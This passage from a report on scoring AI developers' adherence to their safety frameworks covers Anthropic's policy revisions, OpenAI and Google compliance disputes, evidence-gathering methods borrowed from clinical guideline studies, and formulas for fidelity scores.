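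Four smaller revisions followed. In version 3.1 (April), Anthropic clarified its threshold for automated research and said it remained free to pause in other circumstances. In version 3.2, later that month, it gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, the power to request outside review of Risk Reports. Version 3.3 (May) changed the threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons from models that could significantly help a team of experts to models that could stand in for scarce specialists. The new threshold requires a more capable model, but Anthropic also lowered the scale of harm required, from far beyond COVID-19 to comparable with it.

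Version 3.4 (July) revised the research threshold again and restricted the unredacted Risk Reports to a group of at least 200 employees. It also required Anthropic to disclose when it redacts the public version. Anthropic still listed 3.4 as the current version on 2 December 2026.

### Why Anthropic dropped the pause

In its announcement of version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) gave three connected reasons for the change. First, it had expected its thresholds to produce clear warnings that would persuade governments and competitors to act, but the test results were ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but even a long laboratory trial did not establish that the risk was high. Second, governments had moved slowly. Third, some of the later safeguards might be impossible for one company to achieve alone, since the research organisation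 RAND considers security against the most capable states currently out of reach. Anthropic could have defined the higher levels so loosely that compliance was easy, but it thought this would defeat the purpose of the policy.

Karnofsky (2026) led the rewrite of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and had pushed for it since February 2025. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he argues that the old policy worked when it set an ambitious but achievable target. For example, making models resistant to jailbreaks (prompts that get round the safeguards) needed cooperation from many teams, and he believes Anthropic would not have reached its current level of resistance without something like the policy.

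The higher levels had the opposite effect. Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance that models would cross the next thresholds within two years, and Karnofsky saw no plausible way to have the required security ready by then without a pause or something close to one. Staff knew that declaring a threshold crossed could badly damage the company and, in his view, bring the public little benefit. This created the pressure to conclude that models lacked the relevant capabilities.

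If Karnofsky is right about the pressure, a high fidelity score under a strict framework may be misleading, because a company can keep every promise if the people who judge the triggers never find that those for the most demanding commitments have been met. A borderline case arose just before the rewrite, at a lower threshold than the ones he discusses. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic determined that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold for automating entry-level research. Crossing it would have obliged the company to write a case on misalignment risk. Anthropic added that ruling this out was increasingly difficult and required more subjective judgment than it would like. Two weeks later, version 3.0 removed the threshold. Anthropic did publish a report on the model's potential for sabotage, which covered much of the work the case would have required, and there is no evidence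 that its determination was wrong. But even if it was wrong, a scorer who used the version in force on each day would find no breach.

Critics saw the rewrite as confirmation that companies abandon such promises when they become burdensome. Gallagher notes that Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht had predicted this in July 2024, and she considers the case more important than the alleged breaches elsewhere because current laws can't deal with it. Williams and Freund worried that reporting high risk would never cause as much alarm as a pause, and that other companies would copy the cuts without copying the new reporting. Anthropic still sets its own goals and grades its own progress. Version 3.0 required outside review of a Risk Report only if the report covered a highly capable model and was heavily redacted. Since version 3.2, Anthropic must also arrange a review whenever the Long-Term Benefit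 Trust requests one.

Williams and Freund nevertheless came to support the change. They thought Anthropic's best option was to drop the promise openly. It could instead have kept the promise and paused, which it believed would have left it behind less careful rivals, or kept the promise and later invoked the escape clause, which would have given it a reason to understate the risk it was adding. Their argument is persuasive if Anthropic was never likely to pause, as they already suspected. It is a weaker answer to people who had believed the promise for more than two years, and Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself. A frozen baseline is useful for addressing these people's complaint because it still scores Anthropic against the original promise.

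Anthropic has since gone beyond the text of its framework. On 30 November 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that it had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up with development (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Outside the competitor clauses, the current version, 3.4, leaves such a pause to the company's discretion, so the pause would normally earn no credit against that version. Against version 2.2 it might count as a promise kept, if there was evidence that the safeguards had fallen short of the required standard.

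### When a company has two frameworks

Some developers now have two frameworks in force, one to comply with the law and one they describe as voluntary. Anthropic has its Frontier Compliance Framework for California's law alongside the voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy. Gallagher describes the compliance framework as much thinner, with risk tiers but no binding safeguards for them. Nathan Calvin of Encode made a similar criticism in October 2026, adding that the framework has no binding provisions on models used inside the company. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, reports that Amodei defended both the compliance framework and version 3.0 of the Responsible Scaling Policy as necessary for flexibility.

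Differing definitions are one ordinary reason for having two documents. Anthropic explains in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) that it uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning, whereas laws such as California's set specific thresholds. That doesn't explain why the binding text promises less, though. A likelier explanation is that the state can fine a company for breaking its legal framework, so each firm promise there carries a risk that the same promise in a voluntary framework does not.

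A scorer should itemise both documents and report a separate result for each. A combined score would hide cases where a company fully complies with a thin legal text but neglects a detailed voluntary one. It could also hide the reverse, which is roughly what a watchdog alleged about OpenAI.

In May 2026 OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework, which it describes as applying parts of its wider safety approach to specific regulatory obligations. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company committed to assessing each new model for cyber offence, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control, and assigning it a risk tier from one to three in each category. Each tier has its own safeguards. In September the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had published no tiers for any major model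 released since May: the preview of GPT-5.6 in June, GPT-5.6 itself in July and GPT-6 Astra in September.

OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied with the law. It called the older Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach and said the newer document explains how its practices align with regulatory requirements. It had assessed the models under the older framework, and its *Path to Astra* rated Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity, the first model to receive that rating.

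That rating shows that OpenAI took the cyber risk seriously, but it doesn't supply the missing tier. A scorer might reasonably treat a "Critical" rating as equivalent to the top tier for cyber offence, if they declare the substitution. They can't do the same for loss of control because, according to the Midas Project, the Preparedness Framework has no such category. The score also depends on whether the item is to assign a tier or to publish one. Outsiders can see that OpenAI published none, but they can't see whether its staff assigned any internally, and OpenAI didn't clarify this in its reply. The evidence therefore supports "not kept" for publication, if the framework or the law requires it, and "undecidable" for assignment.

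No regulator appears to have announced a decision on the allegation by early December 2026. In August, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI was also revising the older text, the Preparedness Framework, after Astra neared the critical threshold for cybersecurity. Anyone scoring the Astra release will need to keep the text that applied on its release date.

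### Updating, adapting and drifting

Only some changes to a framework are retreats, and distinctions used in medicine can help sort them. A guideline panel *updates* a recommendation when, for example, a new trial shows that a lower dose works as well. A clinic *adapts* a guideline when its nurses give an injection that doctors give elsewhere, and patients still get the treatment. Practice *drifts* when busy staff cut a twelve-week exercise course to eight weeks because twelve is hard to run, with no evidence that eight is enough.

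If an AI developer stops following its framework, it can rewrite the framework to match what it now does, and a score against the current text will show no gap. A clinical guideline stays the same when a clinic stops following it, so a researcher can still measure the gap. For a rewritten framework, the best place to look for the gap is the change log. Four questions help to classify each entry.

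1. Does the change make the commitment stricter, looser or neither? Compare the two texts directly, because a company's own summary may understate a change. Anthropic called version 2.2 a minor revision to a footnote, but it changed which attackers the ASL-3 security standard had to stop.

2. What reason did the company give? Evidence that outsiders can check, about the risk or about whether the old rule worked, points to an update. A change in the company's circumstances points to adaptation. Cost, difficulty or competition alone points to drift.

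3. Was the commitment about to fall due? A company that loosens a rule just before it would bind, or just after breaking it, needs better evidence than one that does so years ahead.

4. Does anything else now serve the same purpose? An adaptation keeps the purpose and changes the means.

A looser rule with neither checkable evidence nor a replacement counts as drift. Here is how some of Anthropic's changes come out.

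| Change | Direction | Anthropic's reason | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0: tests every six months, not three | Looser | Short intervals led to rushed tests | Adaptation, though it had just missed the old limit |
| 2.2: ASL-3 security need not stop sophisticated insiders | Looser | Theft by insiders adds little to the relevant risks | Drift: an argument but no new evidence, in the month ASL-3 took effect |
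| 3.0: no general promise to pause | Looser | Competition, ambiguous tests, slow governments | Partly an update, mostly drift |
| 3.2: trust can request outside review | Stricter | None given | Tightening |
| 3.4: fewer staff see unredacted Risk Reports | Looser | Sensitive information in a growing company | Adaptation |
| 3.4: research threshold excludes AI gains that only offset a slowdown | Looser | Closer to the original intent | Unclear |

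The entry for version 3.0 is the most debatable. Anthropic learned something about its tests and published its reasons for the change, which clinics that drift seldom do. One could also treat competition as a local condition and call the change an adaptation. But an adaptation has to preserve the essential components, and the duty to act on test results is among the likeliest of these. Risk Reports and the Roadmap replace some of the old policy's openness and some of its pressure on staff, but neither requires Anthropic to hold back a model.

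Karnofsky objects to treating any loosening of a framework as suspect, and wants people to ask only whether a change is good on its merits. That is fair when judging whether a framework is adequate, and a change that counts as drift may still be wise. But fidelity is whether a company did what it said it would, and a researcher can't measure that by scoring only against the latest version.

Anthropic's records make this easier. The company keeps every earlier version of the policy on its website, several with the changes marked. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* preserves the original wording of each Roadmap goal that the company has completed or substantially changed. One such goal was a method for finding jailbreaks that would outperform all the outside participants in the company's bug bounty, which pays people to report jailbreaks. Anthropic set the goal on 19 February 2026 with a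 target of 1 January 2027, and recorded it as completed on 6 October. A scorer can check that claim against the original wording even though the goal is no longer in the Roadmap.

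## Gathering evidence of what a company did

Much of the public record on safety frameworks consists of companies' accounts of their own work, such as Anthropic's note that it completed its jailbreak goal on 6 October 2026. A researcher who wants more evidence can survey companies, interview staff, read internal records or inspect the systems directly. Each method generally costs more than the one before and needs more cooperation from the company. Studies of doctors and surgical teams give some idea of how badly the cheaper kinds of evidence can mislead.

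### Public statements

Model cards, system cards, blog posts and replies to journalists are very easy to collect. They are usually dated, and anyone can check them. If a company promised to publish something, they may be all the evidence a researcher needs for that item.

They are also fairly reliable when a company reports something that reflects badly on it, as xAI did with its model's 71.9% dishonesty rate. When Anthropic reviewed its first year under its policy, it listed three lapses besides the late tests. It had replaced the tasks specified for its autonomy test, although on one reading the policy required a formal update first. It had run some tests without basic techniques for bringing out a model's abilities, such as having it reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. And it had not designed its tests in one domain to establish the sixfold safety buffer that the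 policy then required. A company has little reason to invent failures, so a scorer can accept these. But a scorer can't tell from the list what Anthropic overlooked or left out, and Anthropic itself judged the risk from all the lapses to be minimal.

Favourable statements deserve less trust, and silence is even harder to interpret. A company that publishes no test results may have skipped the test, or run it and kept the results private.

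### "Not done" and "not shown"

Google's Deep Think update of 12 February 2026 improved performance enough that it appeared to trigger the company's promise of new evaluations. The Midas Project asked Google whether it had published any. According to Gallagher, a spokesperson replied that Deep Think ran on the older Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied. When the group asked again, the spokesperson added that Google had "conducted additional safety evaluations" and that these confirmed the model was safe to launch. A week after the release, Google published Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Gallagher takes this as a sign that Deep Think had been running on a new model. If so, people had used an unannounced model for seven days while Google cited tests of its predecessor.

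There isn't enough evidence to conclude that Google skipped the tests. A score of "not done" requires positive evidence, such as an admission, a gap in a log that should be complete, or consistent testimony from the staff who would have run the test. A score of "not shown" requires only an unsuccessful search, so the scorer should record where they looked, what they asked the company, and when. "Not shown" is one reason for marking an item undecidable.

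The commitment, as Gallagher describes it, is to run evaluations, which does not require publishing them. Not publishing is therefore not a breach in itself, and the evaluations should be recorded as "not shown". Google's second reply is weak evidence that it ran them, because it gave no dates, results or test names. The later model card could not settle the matter alone either, since Google might have run the tests in it after 12 February. A dated log that named the model version would settle it, and Google could show it to a reviewer in confidence.

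### Company surveys

A survey lets a researcher ask every developer the same questions, including ones their publications don't answer. It requires little besides the time to write the questions and follow up with developers who haven't replied. However, respondents know which answers look good, which may bias what they report.

Adams, Soumerai and colleagues (1999), in *Evidence of self-report bias in assessing adherence to guidelines*, identified 326 studies, published between 1980 and 1996, of how well clinicians followed guidelines. In ten of these, they could compare what clinicians said they did with a more objective measure of the same practice, such as medical records, prescriptions or visits by actors posing as patients. Clinicians overstated their adherence in 87% of the 37 comparisons, and the median overstatement was 27 percentage points.

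An error of this size is larger than the improvement many guideline programmes achieve, so a survey could easily miss a real change or show one that never happened. Adams and colleagues suspect that clinicians gave the socially approved answer, or the one they thought the interviewer wanted. Two of the five exceptions fit this explanation, because they came from a study of general practitioners who apparently did not know the guidelines and so had no approved answer to give. AI developers wrote their own frameworks, so they will nearly always know the approved answer.

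Researchers can't correct an AI company's answers by subtracting 27 points. The figure comes from only ten studies, which covered clinicians treating patients, not companies reporting on themselves. The objective measures also had faults. Doctors sometimes examine a patient without recording it, which makes the overstatement look larger than it is.

More specific questions can reduce the problem. It is easy to answer yes to "Do you test models before release?" It is harder to give a false answer by accident to "On what date did you finish testing this model for help with biological weapons, and who signed the report?", and a researcher may later be able to check the reply. It also helps if a named executive signs the answers. California bans misleading statements about compliance, so a large developer that exaggerates in a signed answer takes some risk.

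### Staff interviews

Interviews can reveal what nobody wrote down, such as whether a team had enough time for its tests or whether a safety manager's objection ever delayed a release. The people who do the work are often the most useful to interview. Homewood and colleagues treat interviews with senior executives as evidence of how a company intends to govern itself, and interviews with ordinary staff as evidence of how its procedures function day to day.

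*Multiple Interacting Factors Influence Adherence, and Outcomes Associated with Surgical Safety Checklists* (Gagliardi, Straus and colleagues, 2014) reports interviews with 51 nurses, surgeons and anaesthetists about a checklist that surgical teams should go through together before anaesthesia, before the first incision and before the patient leaves the room. The interviews showed that teams went through the checklist inconsistently and often recorded it as complete when it was not. A researcher with only the hospital's records would not have discovered this, so records are not always better evidence than interviews.

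Interviews are still a form of self-report, and four of the ten studies that Adams and colleagues compared used interviews. They also take up staff time, and an outside researcher may have to rely on whoever is willing to talk. People the company chooses may be unusually loyal, and former employees may have left because they were unhappy. Researchers can guard against these biases by asking several people separately about the same event, and by asking what happened and when before asking whether the company kept its promise.

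### Internal records

Internal records include test results, approval emails, incident reports and automatic system logs. They are especially useful because they usually carry dates, which can show whether a test came before a release. However, Homewood and colleagues rate evaluation results and system logs as highly confidential, and documents that describe a procedure as much less confidential. Companies will therefore find it easiest to share procedural documents, which provide the least evidence of what the company did.

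Some records are also self-reports. *Implementing a surgical checklist* (Levy, Senter and Hawkins, 2012) studied a children's hospital whose electronic records showed 100% compliance with its surgical checklist. According to *Surgical checklists* (Treadwell, Lucas and Tsou, 2013), a review of 33 studies, the teams had completed more than seven of the 13 required items in only four of 172 cases, about 2%. Staff were often confused about when to go through the items and who should prompt them.

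A Danish study, *Does the Surgical Safety Checklist need a co-pilot?* (Møller, Sørensen and colleagues, 2025), compared video of 45 gynaecological operations with the patients' electronic records and found a smaller but still large gap.

| Measure | On video | In the records |
|---|---|---|
| Checks before the first incision took place at all | 100% | 100% |
| Checks before the patient left the room took place at all | 80% | 93% |
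| Average share of all checklist items completed | 47% | 89% |
| Team members introduced themselves | 7% | 96% |
| Team discussed the risk of heavy blood loss | 4% | 69% |

The two sources agreed perfectly on whether the checks before the first incision took place, but differed greatly on what the team did during them. An item such as "hold a safety review before release" has the same weakness, because a company could hold the meeting every time and review very little.

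The video figures understate how many checks staff did, because Møller and colleagues marked an item as done only if somebody said it aloud at the right moment. Staff had checked the anaesthesia machine without announcing it, and they counted sponges and instruments in every operation, though usually too early. So part of the gap comes from checks that staff did, but not as written. These departures still count against fidelity, but they may matter less for the patient. The study covered only one operating room.

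The Danish nurses ticked boxes because the hospital wanted a completed form, whereas a prescription is part of treating the patient. AI companies have both kinds of record. A signed release checklist is like the hospital form, but a log of the computing jobs that ran an evaluation is a by-product of the work, and faking it would take deliberate effort. Given a choice, researchers should ask for records like the log.

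Researchers with limited access also have to decide which commitments to check most closely. Treadwell and colleagues describe a Thai hospital where staff complied well with checklist items that were already hospital policy and poorly with those that were not routine. If AI companies behave similarly, they are most likely to break commitments to do things they were not already doing, so those commitments deserve the closest checking.

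Poor evidence of fidelity can also leave a study of effect inconclusive. Møller and colleagues describe a disputed study of 101 Ontario hospitals. The study reported 98% use of the checklist but found no drop in deaths or complications after the hospitals introduced it. Critics objected that the 98% was self-reported. Without a better measure, nobody could tell whether the checklist had failed or the teams had not really used it.

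### Direct inspection

Reviewers can watch a procedure from start to finish, look at the dashboards that staff use to monitor a model, or test a safeguard themselves. For example, they could stage a mock incident and see whether the on-call engineer responds as the framework requires. Direct checks like these give the strongest evidence that a safeguard exists and works. They are also the most expensive, because they need technical experts and sometimes a lot of computing power. Access to a model's internals creates a risk of theft as well.

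A researcher can inspect a released model without special access by using it as an ordinary customer and checking whether it refuses dangerous requests, much as the actors in the medical studies posed as ordinary patients. The company then has no chance to prepare. But this method can't assess models that only the company's staff use, the security of the model weights, or the decisions behind a release.

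Inspection mostly shows how things are on the day, which may differ from how they were when the commitment fell due. People may also behave better when they know someone is watching. The teams at the Danish hospital knew about the cameras, but the hospital had been recording operations for nearly a year before the study, which probably reduced this effect. If the cameras did make the teams more careful, the teams would normally have completed less than 47% of the checklist.

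### How a compliance review works

A compliance review can combine all these kinds of evidence, and reviewers can see confidential material. The company normally decides how much reviewers see and what happens to the findings. Homewood and colleagues suggest three packages for companies that commission a review voluntarily.

| | Minimalist | More ambitious | Comprehensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | A large accounting firm | The same, with a firm that tests AI models | The same, with experts in several fields |
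| Evidence | Public documents, organisation charts, board minutes and similar | Also internal procedures and reports, and staff interviews | Also everyday messages, system logs and direct tests |
| Made public | That a review took place | The overall result | A summary report |
| Shared privately | Nothing | A summary, with governments and major customers among others | Detailed results, with the same groups |
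| After a failure | No delay to any work | Some work waits until a few key areas comply | Some work waits until more areas comply |
| Timing | When the company chooses | Every 12 months | Every 12 months |

Homewood and colleagues propose pairs of reviewers because no single type of firm has all the skills needed. The "Big Four" accounting firms (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC) have long experience of compliance work and handling secrets, but know little about advanced AI. Firms such as METR know AI well but, as of May 2025, had never done a compliance review. Law firms are good at interviewing, and legal privilege can protect what they find. That protection may encourage a company to be frank, but it could also keep the findings from researchers permanently.

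The rows on evidence and on what becomes public are the important ones for measuring fidelity. After a minimalist review, a company could truthfully announce that an independent firm had reviewed its compliance, even though the firm had seen only charts, minutes and other high-level documents. Homewood and colleagues acknowledge that such sources give limited assurance and may not reveal where practice has departed from policy. Even the more ambitious package gives the public only an overall result. A researcher could record that result as one piece of evidence but couldn't use it to score individual items.

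A review has more force if failing it has consequences. The company can name in advance the work it would have to delay, such as training a model, using it internally or releasing it. Under the middle option, however, the company could choose which of the reviewer's findings to accept and then decide whether it had failed. A strict rule would remove some of this freedom, but it would also make a bad finding more damaging to the company. Karnofsky described the pressure that burdensome thresholds created to find models safe, and reviewers who want to be hired again could face similar pressure.

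The timing of a review also affects its result. If staff know that a review comes every January, they may follow the rules more carefully then. A review before each major release would prompt that extra care when the risk is greatest, though companies will resist anything that could delay a launch. Reviews are least informative when the company chooses the date, because it can wait until its compliance looks good.

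Homewood and colleagues discuss several problems with these reviews, most of which have workable remedies. One is security. They cite a study that found 247 incidents involving various kinds of third parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020. A company can limit each reviewer's access, log every file they open and have them read sensitive documents in a secure room. Reviews also require money for fees and lawyers, and a lot of staff time. Appointing a single contact person and doing an internal review beforehand can reduce these demands, though they may still be too much for a small company.

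Conflicts of interest are harder to avoid. A reviewer who also sells the company other services has a reason to be lenient, and Homewood and colleagues include model evaluations among those services. This complicates their suggestion of adding an evaluation firm, because the firms that know a developer's models best may already work for it. The company could choose a firm that doesn't work for it, or an independent body could approve the choice.

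Self-censorship by employees is probably the most serious problem, because it usually makes compliance look better than it is. Employees may fear retaliation, doubt that speaking up will change anything, or worry about breaking a confidentiality agreement. They may also own shares that would lose value if a release were delayed. Suggested remedies include anonymous surveys, private interviews, whistleblower protection and a clear explanation of what staff may tell the reviewer. Homewood and colleagues also suggest bonuses for compliance. These might improve conduct, but they would also give staff another reason to report compliance, so researchers should be wary of self-reports from companies that pay such bonuses.

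### Arrangements in place by December 2026

Anthropic has adopted some of these remedies. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust receives regular briefings, and since April 2026 it has had the power to request reviews of the company's Risk Reports and to approve the outside reviewers. The company therefore no longer has sole control over who examines its work. A review of a Risk Report could show whether Anthropic's account of the danger is sound, which is closer to a question of adequacy, but it would not necessarily cover whether the company kept each of its commitments. A researcher would need a compliance review for that. Homewood and colleagues reported in 2025 that both Anthropic and G42 had committed to commissioning such reviews.

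In March 2026 Anthropic published an updated policy on reporting noncompliance and preventing retaliation, which it had introduced internally the month before. The policy gave employees more ways to report a suspected breach and a new way to ask informally whether something might be a breach. This should make it easier for staff to speak up, but it is less useful for measurement. Even if Anthropic published the number of reports every year, a rise could mean either more breaches or more trust in the system. The findings of each investigation would be much more informative. The informal questions could also help by showing which commitments staff find unclear.

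The newest arrangement is a voluntary accord that SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed with the White House in September 2026. It contained four commitments but no dates. Stan (2026) reports in *AI labs agree to hire external safety auditors by 31 December* that the companies agreed deadlines in early December with the government's AI task force, which Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton chairs.

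| Deadline | Commitment | What an outsider could establish |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | Whether the company says it has a team |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor | Whether it names one |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls | Whether it did so, and what it promised |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls | Little, unless it publishes the standards |
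| 31 January 2027 | Aim for an independent board committee to meet and check compliance | Whether it reports a meeting |

The roadmap is the easiest item to score, because the company only has to announce it. The roadmap could also contain new dated promises that researchers can check later. The board meeting is the hardest to score, because a company that aimed to hold one and failed would still have met the commitment.

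The auditors could eventually provide much better evidence than outsiders have now, but that depends on terms the published deadlines leave open. An auditor might check a company's safety framework, or only the new controls and standards. The deadlines also don't specify which records an auditor may see, whether anyone outside the company will read the findings, or what happens if the findings are bad. The companies didn't agree on a date for the audits to finish either, so researchers may know who all six auditors are long before they learn what any of them found.

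## Calculating a fidelity score

After gathering the evidence, a researcher marks each commitment on the list as kept, broken, undecidable or not yet due. Combining these results into a score makes it easier to compare companies, or to follow one company over time. But the same results can earn a company 85%, 75% or a fail, depending mostly on how the scorer treats missing evidence and commitments that are not yet due.

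### The four parts of fidelity

Carroll and colleagues measure fidelity as adherence, meaning how closely staff follow what a programme's designers prescribed. Adherence has four parts. *Content* is what staff deliver, such as the exercises in a course of physiotherapy. *Coverage* is whether everyone who should receive the programme does. *Frequency* and *duration* are whether they receive it as often and for as long as the designers intended. Each part has a rough equivalent in a safety framework.

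| Part | Possible measure for a safety framework |
|---|---|
| Content | Share of the promised tests and safeguards that the company carried out as described |
| Coverage | Share of the models within the framework's scope that went through the process |
| Frequency | Rounds of testing or reports completed, divided by the number due |
| Duration | Days a safeguard was running, divided by the days it should have run |

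Suppose a company's framework covers two models. The company runs every promised test on its main model but none on the smaller one, and it switches off a promised misuse filter for one month of the year. Its content score for testing is 100% on the main model, but its coverage score is 50% because it tested only one of the two models. The filter's duration score is 92% because it ran for 11 of 12 months.

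Researchers often measure only some dimensions of fidelity. *Comparison of registered and published intervention fidelity assessment in cluster randomised trials* (Pérez, Minoyan and colleagues, 2018) reviewed 90 trials of public health programmes in poorer countries. Of the 65 that assessed fidelity, 92% reported on content, about half on coverage, about half on frequency and only 14% on duration. Five trials reported on all four. Studies of AI companies could easily have the same gaps, because a published test report is evidence of content, but researchers usually need internal logs to find out how long a safeguard stayed on.

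Carroll and colleagues also list four moderators that can raise or lower fidelity: the complexity of the programme, the support staff get (such as training and feedback), the quality of delivery, and how willing people are to take part. For example, teachers who liked a school health programme tended to follow it more closely. Pérez and colleagues used a later version of Carroll's framework that adds recruitment and context. At an AI company, the moderators might include a vague safety framework, a lack of trained testers, executives who see the safety framework as a nuisance, or a competitor's sudden release.

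Researchers should record moderators separately from the score, because moderators help to explain it. If they were included, a company could score higher for its enthusiasm even while breaking its promises.

Quality of delivery is hard to classify because earlier researchers often counted it as part of fidelity. Carroll and colleagues allow this where there is a clear benchmark. For example, Anthropic admitted that it had run some tests without basic techniques for bringing out a model's abilities. If its policy required those techniques, the company only partly kept the commitment. If it didn't, the poor testing is a moderator, and perhaps a sign that the policy was inadequate.

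### Turning the parts into numbers

*Measuring implementation fidelity in a cluster-randomized pragmatic trial* (Olson, McCreedy and colleagues, 2022) quantifies all four parts. The study covered 27 American nursing homes that played residents with dementia the music they had loved when young, to try to calm agitation. An earlier trial of the programme had found no overall effect, and its researchers blamed inconsistent delivery.

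To score content, three researchers read the programme's manual separately and then agreed on six core components, such as labelling each music player for one resident and giving residents different playlists. They scored each home on all six and added up the scores. Coverage was the number of residents who started the programme. Frequency was the share of those residents for whom nursing staff used the music at least once a week, according to staff interviews. Duration was the minutes of music per resident per day, estimated from the devices' play counts.

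Olson and colleagues then split the homes into thirds on each of the four parts, gave them 1, 2 or 3 points, and added the points together. The totals covered the whole possible range, from 4 to 12, and averaged 8. The correlations between the parts were surprisingly weak. The rank correlation between content and coverage was about 0.1, and between content and duration it was slightly below zero. The strongest, between content and frequency, was 0.43. Measuring only content would therefore have revealed little about how much music residents heard.

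This method is weak because it compares the homes with each other and not with the manual. The manual recommended 30 minutes of music a day, yet homes that managed only 16 to 28 minutes got 2 points out of 3. On coverage, a home with 13 residents in the programme got 1 point, the same as a home with 4, while a home with 15 got 3. Scoring twelve AI companies this way would always put four in the top third, even if all twelve had broken most of their promises. Scoring them against the text of their frameworks makes more sense.

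Olson and colleagues also chose some of their measures after the trial, from data they had collected for other reasons, and acknowledge that these may not quite fit what they wanted to measure. A researcher scoring AI companies has a further reason to choose the measures first, because choosing them once the results are known makes it easy to favour or punish a company.

### Three formulas

Suppose $n$ of a company's commitments fell due. Let $k_i$ be 1 if the company kept commitment $i$ and 0 if it broke it. The simple share is the proportion that it kept:

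$$S = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} k_i$$

A weighted share gives each commitment a weight $w_i$, so that important ones count for more:

$$S_w = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i k_i}{\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i}$$

An all-or-none score is 1 if the company kept every commitment that fell due, and 0 if it broke any:

$$A = \prod_{i=1}^{n} k_i$$

*Composite measures of quality of health care* (Kara, Valentin and colleagues, 2022) found 145 studies that combined measures of care into a single score. About 60% used some form of simple share, and a third used all-or-none scoring. Only a quarter gave any reason for their choice of method.

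All-or-none scoring is useful when doing part of a job achieves little. A company that tests a model and finds that it has crossed a threshold, but then applies no safeguard, has completed two of three steps without protecting anyone. According to Kara and colleagues, all-or-none scoring is also useful when nearly everyone does well, because the simple share of steps completed then hardly varies. But applied to a whole framework, it penalises a late report as heavily as an unprotected model. Barclay, Dixon-Woods and Lyratzopoulos (2018), in *The problem with composite indicators*, object for the same reason to a measure of bowel surgery that weights a long hospital stay the same as death. For safety frameworks, all-or-none scoring is probably best kept for small groups of commitments that depend on each other.

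Some commitments fall due many times. Say a company promises to test every model before release and to commission an outside review once a year. It tests all ten of its models but skips the review. If each occasion counts equally, the company scores 10 out of 11, or 91%. If the scorer averages the percentages for the two commitments, it scores 50%. The first figure fairly summarizes how often the company did what it should. The second better shows that it ignored one promise altogether, and a company can't improve it by releasing lots of minor models.

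A scorer can also give partial credit by letting $k_i$ take values between 0 and 1. If credit is given in steps, the score can drop suddenly at an arbitrary point. Barclay and colleagues describe a British stroke rating that gives a hospital 100 points if its typical time to treatment is under 30 minutes and 90 if it is between 30 and 40, so a difference of two seconds can lower a hospital's score by ten points. They suggest a sliding scale instead. For late safety tests, a scale might run from 1 for tests on time to 0 for tests 30 days late. Anthropic's three-day delay in 2024 would then score 0.9, compared with 0 on a yes-or-no score. Yes-or-no scores are simpler to apply, though, and leave less room for argument.

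### A worked case

A hypothetical company has 20 commitments, 12 of which fall due during the year. It keeps nine and breaks two, and there is no evidence either way about the remaining one.

| Method | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Commitments that never fell due count as kept; unknown counts as broken | (9 + 8) / 20 | 85% |
| Only commitments that fell due; unknown counts as broken | 9 / 12 | 75% |
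| Only commitments that fell due; unknown counts as kept | 10 / 12 | 83% |
| Only commitments that fell due; unknown left out | 9 / 11 | 82% |
| All-or-none | Two broken | Fail |

The 85% is the least useful of these figures, because eight of the 17 successes are promises that the company never had to act on. The company could raise the score to 93% just by adding 20 promises about unlikely emergencies that never happened.

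Medical researchers generally avoid this problem by counting only the occasions when care was due. *Performance of hospitals according to the ESC ACCA quality indicators*, a study of heart-attack care in the UK, left out patients who had declined a treatment or for whom it was unsuitable. But an AI company often decides for itself whether a commitment is due, so the scorer should note who decided and on what evidence.

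Counting only the commitments that fell due gives a range of 75% to 83%, and that range is the best summary of the evidence. With $K$ commitments kept, $B$ broken and $U$ unknown, the true share must be somewhere between these limits:

$$\frac{K}{K+B+U} \quad \text{and} \quad \frac{K+U}{K+B+U}$$

A wide range means that the researcher needs more evidence, and no choice of formula can make up for it.

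Leaving out the unknown item gives a score of 82%, but this assumes that the company does as well on commitments that can't be checked as on those that can. The company has more reason to publish evidence of the promises it kept than of those it broke, so 82% is probably too high. Something similar may have happened with the American government's star ratings for hospitals, which average whatever measures are available. Barclay and colleagues report that hospitals that supplied more kinds of data got systematically worse ratings, though it is unclear how much of this was bias.

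People sometimes disagree about whether a commitment fell due, as with OpenAI's safeguards against misalignment. Suppose the invented company says that one of its two broken commitments never applied. By its count, 11 commitments fell due. It kept nine and broke one, and the outcome of the other is unknown, so its score is between 82% and 91%. The scorer should publish both ranges and name the disputed commitment.

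Weights can change the result even more. If the two broken commitments were a test for a dangerous capability and the safeguard that depends on it, a scorer might count each three times. The range would then fall to 56–63%.

Publishing the number of commitments that fell due also helps. Specialist hospitals report fewer measures than general ones for the American star ratings, and 87% of them got four or five stars in 2015, compared with 28% of all hospitals. They may have been better hospitals, or the few measures that applied to them may have reflected their quality poorly. The same doubt applies to a company that scores 100% on three commitments.

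### The White House commitments

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang et al., 2025) was the first comprehensive attempt to score AI companies on their promises to a government. The promises date from 2023 and cover more than a safety framework does. The evidence stops at 31 December 2024, so the scores don't show how the companies behave now.

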